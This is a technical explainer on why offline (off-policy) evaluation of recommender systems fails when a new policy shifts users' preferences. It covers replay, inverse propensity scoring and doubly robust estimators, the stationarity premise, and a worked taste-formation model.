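# Why offline evaluation fails when a recommender changes its users' preferences

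## Judging a new recommender from old records

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large catalogue, the few items a person will see, such as the next video in an app, the products on a shop's front page, or the posts at the top of a feed. Companies often revise these systems, and before releasing a new version they want to know whether it will do better than the current one. Offline evaluation estimates the new version's performance from records the company collected while an older version was running. More than 70% of published studies on recommenders rely on this method, according to a count cited in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026).

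"Offline evaluation" can refer to several practices. The simplest is to hide part of each user's history and check whether the new system can predict it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *KuaiRand* that a good score on this check doesn't show how the system would do with items outside the hidden part. Off-policy evaluation tries to answer the larger question of how users would respond if the new system chose what to show them, and "offline evaluation" here means that practice.

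### What the records contain

A policy is the rule a recommender uses to choose what to show a user, given what it knows about that user. Most policies are partly random, so a policy gives each item a probability of being shown in each situation.

In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) use the example of a streaming service whose home page has one prominent slot. When a user arrives, a policy picks a playlist, podcast or audiobook for the slot based on who the user is, the time of day and the day of the week. The reward is 1 if the user streams it and 0 otherwise. A policy's value is the average reward it would earn over all such visits. The logging policy is the one that was running when the service collected its records, and the target policy is the new one whose value the service wants to estimate from those records.

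Each log entry therefore needs to hold the situation, the item shown, the response, and the propensity, which is the probability with which the logging policy showed that item. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) provides a real log with these entries from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion shop. Each row contains scrambled data about the user (age, gender, past clicks), the garment shown, its propensity, and whether the user clicked. For seven days in November 2019, the shop switched at random between a uniform policy, which gave every garment the same chance of being shown, and a learned policy, which used earlier clicks to decide which garments to favour. Users clicked on 0.35% of the garments the uniform policy showed them and 0.50% of those the learned policy showed.

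Such logs are awkward to use because they record responses only to the items the system showed, not to those it could have shown instead. They also contain far more entries for items the old policy was likely to show than for everything else. The logs include propensities so that an analyst can correct for this imbalance.

### Clicks and preferences

Platforms seldom know whether a recommendation pleased anyone, so they count engagement, the user's recorded behaviour, as reward. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking system in April 2023 worked by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The log that Gao and colleagues released from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has twelve signals for every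 clip. Which signals are informative depends partly on how the app displays clips. When it shows a grid of thumbnails, users must tap one to watch, so a tap is a sign of interest. When clips start by themselves, the platform has to use viewing time instead.

A preference is the hidden disposition that makes a user choose some items over others. Clicks are rather indirect evidence of it, as Mancino and colleagues note. The lack of a click is even weaker evidence, since the user may never have come across the item. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) formalize the distinction between preferences and choices. They represent a user's preferences at a given moment as a list of numbers from which one can compute a value for every possible item. An analyst can't observe this list and has to infer it from the user's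 choices, which requires an assumption about how people with given preferences choose.

That assumption can be wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. In their model of a browsing session, the user's impulsive side sometimes moves on to the next item automatically, and the reflective side decides whether to continue the rest of the time. A session can grow longer because the reflective side wants more of the content, or because the impulsive side is making more of the choices. Session length alone does not distinguish these cases, although the user is better off in the first and may be worse off in the second.

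There is some field evidence that what users engage with differs from what they say they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They asked about each tweet whether the person wanted to see such tweets on Twitter. Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the recent ones, and rated the political ones among them 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users at large, and a survey answer is only evidence of a preference, so I would not rely on the exact sizes of these differences.

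### Why companies estimate before they test

The alternative to offline evaluation is a live randomised test, usually called an A/B test, which most practitioners regard as the gold standard. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) describe the usual procedure in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*. The company assigns users to two groups at random, runs one policy on each group, and compares the average rewards. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance and by the policy, so a large enough gap between the averages can be attributed to the policy.

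A live A/B test needs many showings, mainly because the improvements are small and clicks are rare. Suppose a new version would raise the click rate from 0.35%, the rate under the uniform policy at ZOZOTOWN, to 0.36%. By the usual rule of thumb (5% significance, an 80% chance of detecting the effect), each group needs about 5.6 million showings. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) similarly describes industry experiments that need millions of users and take weeks. Meanwhile, a bad candidate annoys customers and loses revenue. Medicine has the same statistical problem, with treatments in place of recommendations, and Douglas and colleagues remark that a live trial of a doubtful policy there can be unethical.

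An analyst can reuse an existing log, by contrast, at almost no cost, and can score dozens of candidates on it in an afternoon without exposing anyone to them. Companies therefore use offline estimates to eliminate most candidates and run live tests on the few that remain. A live test may still expose a poor candidate whose offline estimate was too high, but if the estimate for a good candidate is too low, the company drops it and probably never discovers the mistake.

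Offline estimates of a single policy's value are usually much less accurate than live tests, but it is less clear that they are worse for choosing between two policies. Konishi and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparisons of two fairly similar algorithms. The ordinary A/B comparison picked the worse algorithm 27.49% of the time, while an offline method that used only one algorithm's log did so 9.05% of the time. The offline method did better because both of its estimates came from the same log. When that log happened to contain unusually eager users, both estimates rose together, and most of the error canceled out in the difference between them. The errors in the two groups of an A/B test are independent, so they do not cancel in this way.

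But this result concerns sampling noise, and Konishi and colleagues assume that the probability of each response to an item in a given situation is fixed from the start. A live test has another advantage that shared noise cannot make up for, because its responses come from people the new policy is serving. If the policy changes those people, the data will reflect whatever change happens before the test ends. An offline estimate has to rely on responses from people served by the old policy.

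### The premise behind the borrowing

Borrowing responses in this way is valid if the mix of users and their responses to each item are the same whichever policy is deployed, an assumption we can call the stationarity premise.

Douglas and colleagues state the premise as two conditions. Situations arrive according to a fixed distribution, and the response in a situation depends only on the item shown there. They consider the second condition reasonable for a home page with a single slot and no contact between users, but warn that it may fail in feeds with several slots or on social networks. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard methods estimate how well a policy would have performed in the past, and that the company then uses this estimate as a forecast. The forecast is valid only if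 users and their responses stay the same.

Users' preferences often change over time. Shimizu and colleagues mention music listeners, who want different songs at weekends than on working days, and whose tastes also change with the seasons. This is passive drift, which is change that the recommender doesn't cause. It can ruin a forecast, but it would happen under any policy, and an old log that spans several weekends contains some information about the next one.

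In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) distinguish passive change from active change, which a system causes through its own past actions. In a recommender, active change is a policy-induced shift, in which the deployed policy changes the users' preferences or their responses. Both kinds of change can occur together, as in the paper's example of social media users whose partisan leanings move with political events and also with the posts the recommender has been suggesting. The recommender's influence is harder to account for offline because it depends on which policy is running, and the target policy has not run yet.

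Carroll and colleagues conclude that whoever chooses a recommender is implicitly choosing how its users will change. They add that the usual engagement measures assign no value to such changes, good or bad. A system could replace a user's preferences altogether and still score well if the user kept clicking. So even if an evaluator correctly predicts how a shift will affect the reward, such as clicks, that prediction doesn't show whether the shift is desirable.

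Even the narrower matter is difficult enough. What happens to an offline estimate if the new policy changes the people it serves?

### A service with two kinds of clip

In a small invented example, a service shows each user one clip a day, either type A or type B. It counts a click as a reward of 1 and anything else as 0. Its log covers 1,000 users over 4 days, for a total of 4,000 entries. For each user on each day, the logging policy chose between the types at random with equal probability, so every propensity in the log is 0.5. Users clicked on 30% of the A clips and 32% of the B clips.

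One user's part of the log might look like this:

| Day | Clip shown | Propensity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.5 | click |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | no click |
| 3 | A | 0.5 | no click |
| 4 | B | 0.5 | no click |

A trajectory is the full sequence of what one user saw and how they responded. The log contains 1,000 trajectories, each four days long.

The service has two candidates to replace the coin toss. The first would show A on odd days and B on even days. The second would show B every day. Either would run for 30 days, and the service wants to know which would get more clicks.

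With about 2,000 showings of each type, a gap of two percentage points could easily be luck (its standard error is about one and a half points). A bigger log would solve this problem, so the example uses 30% and 32% as the exact rates for the four days.

In other respects the log is as good as an evaluator could hope for. The propensities are known and equal, and neither type is rare. Each four-day sequence of clips had a one-in-sixteen chance under the coin flips, so about 62 users will have seen B on all four days, and about as many will have seen A, B, A, B, which is how the first candidate would begin. But no user's trajectory goes beyond day four, and the second candidate would show the same type of clip for thirty days in a row.

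## How logged-data estimators work and where they assume fixed responses

The clip service has 4,000 log entries and two candidates it has never run. Five standard estimators can turn such a log into a forecast for each candidate. They differ mainly in how they correct for the difference between the items the logging policy showed and those the target policy would show.

In the formulas below, $x$ is the situation (the user and the circumstances of the visit), $a$ is the item and $r$ is the reward. The logging policy shows item $a$ in situation $x$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, called the propensity, and the target policy would show it with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$. The log has $n$ entries $(x_i, a_i, r_i)$. In the clip example, $x$ is the day.

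### Replay and the direct method

Replay is the simplest of the five. The analyst goes through the log, keeps each entry in which the target policy would have shown the same item, throws away the rest, and averages the rewards that remain. For a target policy that always picks a single item $\pi(x)$,

$$\hat V_{\text{replay}}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}\,r_i}{\sum_i \mathbf 1\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}$$

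where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the items match and 0 if they don't. For the candidate that shows B every day, replay keeps the 2,000 showings of B. Users clicked on 640 of them, so the estimate is 0.32 clicks a day. For the alternating candidate it keeps 1,000 showings of A from the odd days, with 300 clicks, and 1,000 showings of B from the even days, with 320. That makes 620 clicks in 2,000 showings, or 0.31 a day.

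*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) proved that replay on a long enough log is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over the logs that chance could have produced. The proof assumes that visits are independent draws from one distribution and that the logging policy picks uniformly among $K$ items. Replay then keeps each entry with probability $1/K$ whatever else is true of it, so the remaining entries resemble a sample of visits under the target policy. Replay therefore discards all but about one entry in $K$.

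They also compared replay with live traffic on Yahoo's front page. For ten days in November 2009, one group of visitors saw random articles from a pool of about 20, which produced about 40 million log entries. Another group saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate. Replay on the first group's log gave daily click rates very close to the second group's live rates.

This is good evidence that borrowed responses can work, at least for a news panel over ten days. But the live policy kept showing a visitor the same winning article, which random selection seldom did, and Li and colleagues thought people probably click less on an article they have already seen several times. They therefore counted consecutive views of one article by one person as a single visit. The close agreement is for clicks per distinct view, and the gap might have been larger for clicks per page visit.

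The direct method keeps the whole log. The analyst fits a model $\hat r(x,a)$ that predicts the reward for any item in any situation, and then averages its predictions over the items the target policy would choose:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)$$

With two types of clip, the model can be just the two observed click rates, and the estimates are again 0.32 and 0.31. With real catalogues, the model must extrapolate to items the log rarely contains. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that analysts typically fit the model without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate for items that policy would never show and inaccurate for those it would show most often.

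### Estimators that use propensities

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) needs no model of the users. It multiplies each reward by an importance weight, the target policy's probability of the item divided by its propensity:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

For the B-every-day candidate, each showing of B has weight 1/0.5 = 2 and each showing of A has weight 0, so the estimate is 2 × 640 / 4,000 = 0.32. For the alternating candidate, the estimate is 2 × 620 / 4,000 = 0.31. Weights can be very large when propensities are small. If the logging policy showed an item once in a thousand visits and the target policy would always show it, each click counts as a thousand, and the estimate can vary greatly from one log to another.

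The self-normalised form divides by the total weight instead of by the number of entries:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Self-normalisation helps when chance has given the log slightly too many or too few relevant entries. Suppose the coin had produced 2,050 showings of B and users had clicked on 656 of them, which is still 32%. Plain IPS would give 2 × 656 / 4,000 = 0.328, while the self-normalised estimate would stay at 0.32. However, the self-normalised estimator is only asymptotically unbiased (Jeunen, 2025, *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*), so it has a small bias in small logs that disappears as they grow.

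The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct the model's mistakes:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the service's model wrongly predicts a 25% click rate for B. The direct method would return 0.25 for the B-every-day candidate. On the 2,000 showings of B, the model predicts 500 clicks, but users made 640. The 140 extra clicks have weight 2, so the correction is 2 × 140 / 4,000 = 0.07, which brings the estimate back to 0.32. Dudík and colleagues show that the corrected estimate is unbiased if either the reward model or the propensities are right, provided the analyst fits the model on separate data.

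In this example, all five estimators give 0.32 clicks a day for showing B every day and 0.31 for the alternating policy. Over 30 days that comes to 9.6 and 9.3 clicks per user, so the service would choose to show B every day. Multiplying by 30 assumes that users would click on the thirtieth consecutive B as often as they clicked on the B clips in the four-day log.

### The line of the proof that uses the premise

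The proof that IPS is unbiased also shows where it can fail. Averaging many entries reduces noise without changing the expected value, so the proof can work with one entry picked at random from the log. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ while the logging policy was running, and $p_0(r\mid x,a)$ the probability of reward $r$ when a user in situation $x$ sees item $a$. Let $p_\pi(x)$ and $p_\pi(r\mid x,a)$ be the same two probabilities after the company deploys the target policy. Proofs usually use the same symbols before and after deployment, as Dudík and colleagues do, but separate symbols make it easier to see the assumption that these probabilities stay the same.

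$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E_{\text{log}}[w\,r]
&=\sum_x p_0(x)\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\sum_r r\,p_0(r\mid x,a) && (1)\\
&=\sum_x p_0(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\sum_r r\,p_0(r\mid x,a) && (2)\\
&=\sum_x p_\pi(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\sum_r r\,p_\pi(r\mid x,a) && (3)\ \leftarrow\ \text{stationarity premise}\\
&=V(\pi) && (4)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line 1 describes how a log entry is produced: a situation arises, the logging policy picks an item using only $x$ and chance, and the user responds. In line 2 the propensity cancels. This step needs overlap, because any item that the target policy might show but the logging policy never shows would be missing from the sum. Line 3 replaces the users and responses of the logging period with those that would occur under the target policy. Line 4 defines the target policy's value.

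The log contains only draws from $p_0$, so the justification for line 3 must come from outside the log. Without it, the calculation stops at line 2, which still measures what the target policy's choices would earn from users in the condition the logging policy left them in. The other estimators estimate the same quantity. A perfect reward model learns $p_0(r\mid x,a)$, and replay averages responses drawn from that distribution. The doubly robust estimator protects against a wrong reward model or wrong propensities, but both describe the logging period, so the estimator can have both exactly right and still get the target policy's value wrong.

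### Three parts of the premise

Line 3 relies on two equalities. The first, $p_\pi(x)=p_0(x)$, means that the mix of users and situations stays fixed. A policy that drives parents away and attracts teenagers violates it even if each person responds to every clip just as before. The second, $p_\pi(r\mid x,a)=p_0(r\mid x,a)$, means that the response to each item in each situation stays fixed. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of Bing's advertising system, mentions ways both could fail. Too many irrelevant ads can send people to a competing site, and can also teach those who stay to ignore ads.

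The third part is that earlier recommendations affect neither the situation a user is in today nor how they respond. This lets an analyst treat 4,000 entries from 1,000 people as 4,000 separate visits. Dudík and colleagues contrast their setting with the medical study of treatment sequences, where an earlier treatment usually has a lasting effect on the patient. In their setting, each new situation is drawn independently of past actions.

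Bottou and colleagues call this kind of premise an isolation assumption, a term from thermodynamics. Their basic model covers a single page of search results. When they extend it to the series of pages one person sees, the ads and clicks on each page influence what that person wants at the next search. Each page has a tiny effect, but they write that the effects add up and become measurable after a few weeks. They conclude that an isolation assumption holds only up to a point and needs constant scrutiny.

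Carryover can violate either equality, depending on what the analyst includes in $x$. By day four of the clip log, one user in eight had seen B on all three previous days, whereas every user would have under the B-every-day candidate. If $x$ records only the day, the log's click rate for B on day four is an average over eight possible histories. The rate under the candidate would be different because all its users share one history. If $x$ also lists the earlier clips, the response to a fourth B may be the same under both policies, but the mix of histories differs. Recording more history therefore doesn't fix the one-step estimators, although methods that weight whole trajectories build on it.

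Even without carryover, a user's responses can depend on the policy in other ways, such as through what their friends have been watching.

### Change over time and change with the policy

The log and the deployment differ in both date and policy, so line 3 covers two kinds of invariance. Invariance over time means that, under a given policy, the users and their responses would be the same next month as last month. Invariance to the policy means that, within any one month, they would be the same whichever policy had been running.

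Passive drift breaks only the first. In news, for example, an article stays active for a few hours to two days, and its click rate falls throughout. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) explains that this is a serious problem when replay is used to evaluate an algorithm that learns as it goes. Replay keeps only one entry in $K$, so the algorithm gets a fraction of the views it would have live before each article goes stale, and the guarantee of near-unbiasedness fails badly.

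A policy-induced shift breaks the second kind of invariance but may leave no trend in the log. If the logging policy has run for years and users' habits have settled around it, click rates may be flat throughout the log, and an analyst who tests for drift will find none. The flat rates show how stable users are under the existing policy, but a different policy might still change how they respond.

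The two kinds of change also affect the choice between candidates differently. Suppose a seasonal dip cuts the click rate on both types of clip by five percentage points. The true totals over 30 days would be 8.1 and 7.8 clicks instead of 9.6 and 9.3, so both forecasts would be too high, but B every day would still be the better choice. Now suppose there is no seasonal dip, but a long run of B clips makes people less keen on B. Only the B-every-day forecast would be badly wrong, and the ranking would reverse if the click rate on B fell by an average of more than one percentage point over the month.

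An estimator that asks only about the logging period doesn't have to assume that users stay the same afterwards, but it still assumes that a different policy would not have changed how they responded. Bottou and colleagues ask how a system would have performed during that period with a different model in place, "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They acknowledge that actually swapping the model would have caused such reactions. They advise tracking other quantities alongside revenue, such as human ratings of ad relevance, so that a policy can't look good by wearing out its users.

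### Why the usual checks can pass

Analysts have several routine checks for whether an off-policy estimate is trustworthy. For the B-every-day candidate they give the following results.

| Check | What the analyst computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Lowest propensity among the items the target policy would show | 0.5 |
| Effective sample size | $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$ | 2,000 |
| Mean weight | $\sum_i w_i / n$ | 1 |
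| 95% confidence interval | Self-normalised estimate ± 1.96 standard errors | 0.30 to 0.34 |

These are excellent results, and the first three would be identical if users had never clicked on anything, because rewards don't enter into them.

Overlap makes the cancellation in line 2 valid, and it applies to one choice at a time. The coin toss gave B a probability of one half on any single day, but the probability of B on thirty days in a row would have been about one in a billion.

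Effective sample size is roughly the number of ordinary entries that would give as precise an estimate as the weighted ones. It falls when a few large weights dominate. *CASP* (Chapagain, 2026), a method for choosing between recommenders that first shortlist items and then rank them, uses a closely related measure, the mean squared weight. For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of the IPS estimate is at most the mean squared weight divided by $n$. Here the mean squared weight is 2, so the standard error is at most about 0.022. Chapagain sensibly recommends reporting the effective sample size and the largest weight next to every estimate, but these figures describe only how noisy the estimate of line 2 is.

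The mean weight should be close to one because its expected value, $\sum_x p_0(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)$, equals one when there is overlap. A mean far from one suggests faulty propensities or missing entries.

Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, proved that this check can pass even when hidden confounding badly biases an estimate. Hidden confounding occurs when something absent from the log influences both what the logging policy shows and how users respond. In their simulation, one item pleased 70% of all users, while another pleased everyone in a minority and nobody else. The logging policy showed the second item mostly to that minority, so the item looked excellent in the log. The analyst couldn't see who belonged to the minority and estimated the propensities by counting how often each item appeared. With two million simulated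 entries, IPS estimated that the niche item was the better choice for everybody unless the logging policy was close to uniform.

Yet the expected mean weight was one for every target policy. The standard comparison of propensities with item frequencies also passed, as it had to, because the analyst had derived one from the other. The clip log has exact propensities and no confounding, so this theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But in both cases, a check built only from the policies' choices can't detect an error about responses.

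Confidence intervals do use the rewards, but they measure only how much the estimate would vary between logs from the same period and policy. With a hundred times as many entries and the same click rates, the interval for showing B every day would shrink to between 0.318 and 0.322. If a month of B would lower the rate to 0.28, the larger log would make the service more confident in an estimate that is still too high.

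A misleadingly narrow interval can also have a more ordinary cause, such as a poor reward model. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) applied several estimators to about 10,000 showings from the ZOZOTOWN fashion log to estimate the click rate of the shop's learned policy. The direct method's 95% interval ran from 0.00438 to 0.00474 and missed the actual rate of 0.00420, an error they blame on a poor reward model. The intervals from IPS and its relatives contained the actual rate but were about 0.008 wide, nearly twice the rate itself.

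The ZOZOTOWN log can expose such errors because it also records responses to the learned policy. It is less useful for detecting preference shifts caused by a policy, because returning visitors could have seen recommendations from both policies, and a lasting effect of one could have influenced their responses to the other.

### A current protocol

Lee and colleagues at the online marketplace Thumbtack set out a five-step procedure that gives a fair idea of careful practice in 2026. It is for systems that choose which message to send each user when the outcome the company cares about, such as a purchase, arrives weeks later and the algorithm has to learn from a faster signal. The analyst first checks that messages that do well on the fast signal also do well on the slow outcome. The next two steps are to check whether a personalised policy is worth having, compared with one good message for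 everybody, and whether an algorithm could learn from the signal quickly enough. After these checks, the analyst makes the off-policy estimate, using a doubly robust estimator, properly computed intervals and a check on overlap. The last step is to work out how long a live test would need to run.

In the first step, Lee and colleagues found a problem with the same-day signal. On a large marketplace, users who produced more of it were also more likely to convert (take the action the company wanted). But across the five messages, the ones that did best on the signal tended to do worst on conversions after 30 days, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The researchers say five messages are too few for a precise estimate, but the finding was enough to make them distrust the signal.

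They treat a candidate that passes all five steps as ready only for a live test. One limitation they list is that they don't model how the relation between the fast signal and the eventual outcome changes over time. They suggest repeating the first check periodically as a coarse guard, which would help with drift. But none of the five steps examines whether receiving the chosen messages for months would change how people respond to them.

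### An earlier test of offline scores

Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) used simulations to test how well offline scores predict online performance when users can change. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, they ran eleven recommenders in six artificial environments, ranging from random picks and a list of the most popular items to neural networks. Simulation allowed them to turn preference change on or off while keeping everything else the same, which nobody could do on a real platform.

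In the larger environments, 1,000 simulated users rated 1,700 items on a scale from 1 to 5. Each recommender trained on 100,000 ratings from randomly chosen user-item pairs and was scored offline on two metrics. Root mean squared error measures how far predicted ratings are from the true ones. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) is higher when a recommender puts the best-liked items near the top of its list. Then, at each step of the online simulation, the recommender made recommendations to 200 random users, collected their ratings and retrained on all the data so far, until the simulation had produced 200,000 ratings. Krauth and colleagues measured online performance by the average rating of the recommended items and repeated each run ten times.

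Better offline scores were associated with better online performance in all six environments, although beyond a certain point further gains in nDCG brought little online improvement. This is encouraging for offline evaluation, but preferences responded to recommendations in only one of the six. In that environment, each item belonged to a topic, and recommending it raised the user's liking for that topic by a fixed amount and slightly lowered their liking for all others. Users also became bored and gave lower ratings when they were shown too much of one topic in a short time.

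The most-popular list and the random picks had almost the same nDCG and, when preferences were fixed, performed about equally well online. When preferences could change, the most-popular list did much better, because it kept showing everyone the same few topics and people came to like them. Average liking for each topic started at about 3, and by the end two topics averaged more than 4.5. CF-NADE, one of the neural recommenders, did significantly worse when preferences could change than when they stayed fixed.

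Some of the other mismatches were unrelated to changes in users. AutoRec, another neural recommender, initially performed barely better than random but matched the best systems once it could train on responses to its own recommendations.

Krauth and colleagues assumed a particular rule for how preferences change, and they tested prediction scores rather than importance weighting. But weighting would not have corrected the forecast for the most-popular list. Every topic averaged about 3 in the initial ratings, so any estimator that relied on them would have forecast a rating of about 3 for the list, even with perfect propensities. The rise to 4.5 came from recommendations that users received after those ratings.

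## Preferences altered by a user's own past recommendations

Krauth and colleagues programmed their simulated users both to grow to like what they were shown and to get bored of it. Real people might show either effect, both or neither. The clip service needs to know how someone who has seen only B for 29 days responds to B on day 30.

Four processes could make a user's response to a recommendation differ from the responses in the log. Taste formation is a lasting change in what a person likes. For example, someone who never cared for cooking clips may come to enjoy them after seeing a few every evening. Habituation is the weakening of a reaction through repetition, as when a startling opening shot gets a click in the first week and none by the third. Satiation is a temporary loss of interest after recent exposure. A viewer who has just watched five cooking clips wants something else, but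 may want cooking again tomorrow. Learned inattention occurs when people stop looking at a certain place because they have found that what appears there is seldom worth a look.

If viewers develop a taste for B, the offline estimate for showing B every day will be too low. If they habituate, become satiated or stop looking, it will be too high. The processes also differ in how easily a service could undo them. A day's rest may end satiation, but it probably does little for viewers who have stopped looking, since they won't notice when the clips improve.

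Only taste formation is clearly a change in preference. A satiated viewer still likes cooking clips in the ordinary sense, and people who ignore a slot may well like what is in it. But the stationarity premise is about how users respond, so any of the four can violate it.

### Exposure, behaviour and preference

If people watch more of a genre after a month of recommendations for it, their tastes may not have changed. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) models the viewing of two million Netflix users choosing from about 7,000 titles, and estimates that recommending a title to an average user triples the probability that they watch it. Someone whose home page fills up with crime drama will therefore tend to watch more of it, and may go back to comedies as soon as the page recommends them again.

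They also compared users who receive a recommendation for a title with average users who don't. The first group is much more likely to watch it, for three reasons that don't require a change in taste. Netflix recommends titles to people who were already inclined to watch them, which explains 51.3% of the difference. Another 6.8% is the increase in viewing that a recommendation would produce with any user, and the remaining 41.9% is the additional increase it produces with the users Netflix selects.

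Viewing histories are ambiguous for a similar reason. People who watched B yesterday are more likely to watch B today, perhaps because yesterday's clip drew them in or because they have always liked B. Zielnicki and colleagues trace this problem in economics to work by James Heckman in 1981. Random assignment solves it, so the main field evidence below comes from randomised experiments.

Such experiments may show that the groups saw different items (changed exposure), acted differently (changed behaviour), or came to like different things (changed preference). Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that behaviour and preference influence each other and that new behaviour often comes first. On that view, a change in clicks could be an early stage of a change in preference. To show that preferences changed, an experimenter needs further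 evidence, such as what people say they like or what they choose when everyone has the same options.

### A model of taste formation

In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) study a model of taste formation from research on opinion polarisation. The vector $p_t$ represents the user's preferences at time $t$, and $q$ represents an item. Each number in a vector corresponds to some attribute, such as a genre. All vectors have length 1, so only their directions matter. The user's affinity for the item is the inner product $p_t^\top q$, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

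When the system recommends item $q_t$, the user's preferences become

$$\tilde p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t,\qquad p_{t+1}=\frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1}\rVert_2}$$

The first formula adds a multiple of the item vector to the user's preference vector, in proportion to the user's affinity for the item. The second rescales the result to length 1. The step size $\eta_t>0$ represents how impressionable the user is. The user moves towards the item if the affinity is positive and away from it if the affinity is negative. This strengthening of existing likes and dislikes is called biased assimilation.

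For example, let the first number in each vector stand for B clips and the second for A clips, so a B clip is $(1,0)$ and an A clip is $(0,1)$. A viewer starts at $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and so prefers A. Let $\eta=0.5$, which is large enough to make the movement obvious, and suppose the service shows B twice.

1. The viewer's affinity for B is 0.6, so the update adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the first number and gives $(0.9,\,0.8)$. This vector has length 1.204, and rescaling it gives $(0.747,\,0.664)$.
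2. The affinity for B is now 0.747, so the update adds 0.374 and gives $(1.121,\,0.664)$. Dividing by its length of 1.303 gives $(0.860,\,0.510)$.

The viewer's affinity for B has risen from 0.6 to 0.86, and the affinity for A has fallen from 0.8 to 0.51.

Repeating one item always has this kind of effect. Each showing multiplies the part of the user's vector that lies along $q$ by $1+\eta$ and leaves the part at right angles to $q$ alone. Rescaling doesn't affect the ratio between the two parts, so the sideways part shrinks relative to the other by a factor of $1+\eta$ each time. With a constant step size, after $t$ showings,

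$$\frac{1}{(p_t^\top q)^2}=1+\frac{1}{(1+\eta)^{2t}}\left(\frac{1}{(p_0^\top q)^2}-1\right)$$

For $t=2$ the right-hand side is 1.351, which gives an affinity of 0.860, as before. As $t$ grows, the fraction in front of the bracket goes to zero. The user's preferences therefore converge to $q$ if the initial affinity is positive and to $-q$ if it is negative. Dean and Morgenstern show that they also converge, more slowly, if the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, as it might if people became less impressionable over time.

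In the same model, even an excellent log can mislead. If the same viewer has a much smaller step size, $\eta=0.05$, each B clip multiplies their affinity for B by 1.05 before rescaling, and each A clip does the same to their affinity for A. Equal numbers of A and B clips therefore leave both affinities unchanged. Under the coin toss, average affinities would stay close to 0.6 for B and 0.8 for A throughout the log, and an analyst looking for drift would see almost none. The results below compare forecasts for the two candidates, based on these two averages, with 30-day runs of the model.

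| Candidate | Average affinity forecast from the log | Average affinity over 30 days in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate A and B | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| B every day | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The forecast for the alternating policy is about right, because that policy keeps the viewer's preferences balanced, much as the coin toss did. The forecast for B every day is far too low, so the ranking is wrong. The better-scoring policy is not necessarily the one the service should choose, because after a month this viewer's affinity for A has fallen from 0.8 to 0.29.

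High scores like these are easy to get in the model. Dean and Morgenstern measure a recommender's regret, the total amount by which the affinities fall short of the maximum of 1. If the recommender picks any item for which the user has a positive affinity and keeps recommending it, its regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. A high average rating is therefore poor evidence that the recommender has discovered what the user originally liked. They also study a different objective, which rewards agreement between current and initial preferences, $p_t^\top p_0$. If the catalogue is varied enough and the recommender knows the initial preferences, it can choose a mix of items that leaves the user's preferences approximately unchanged.

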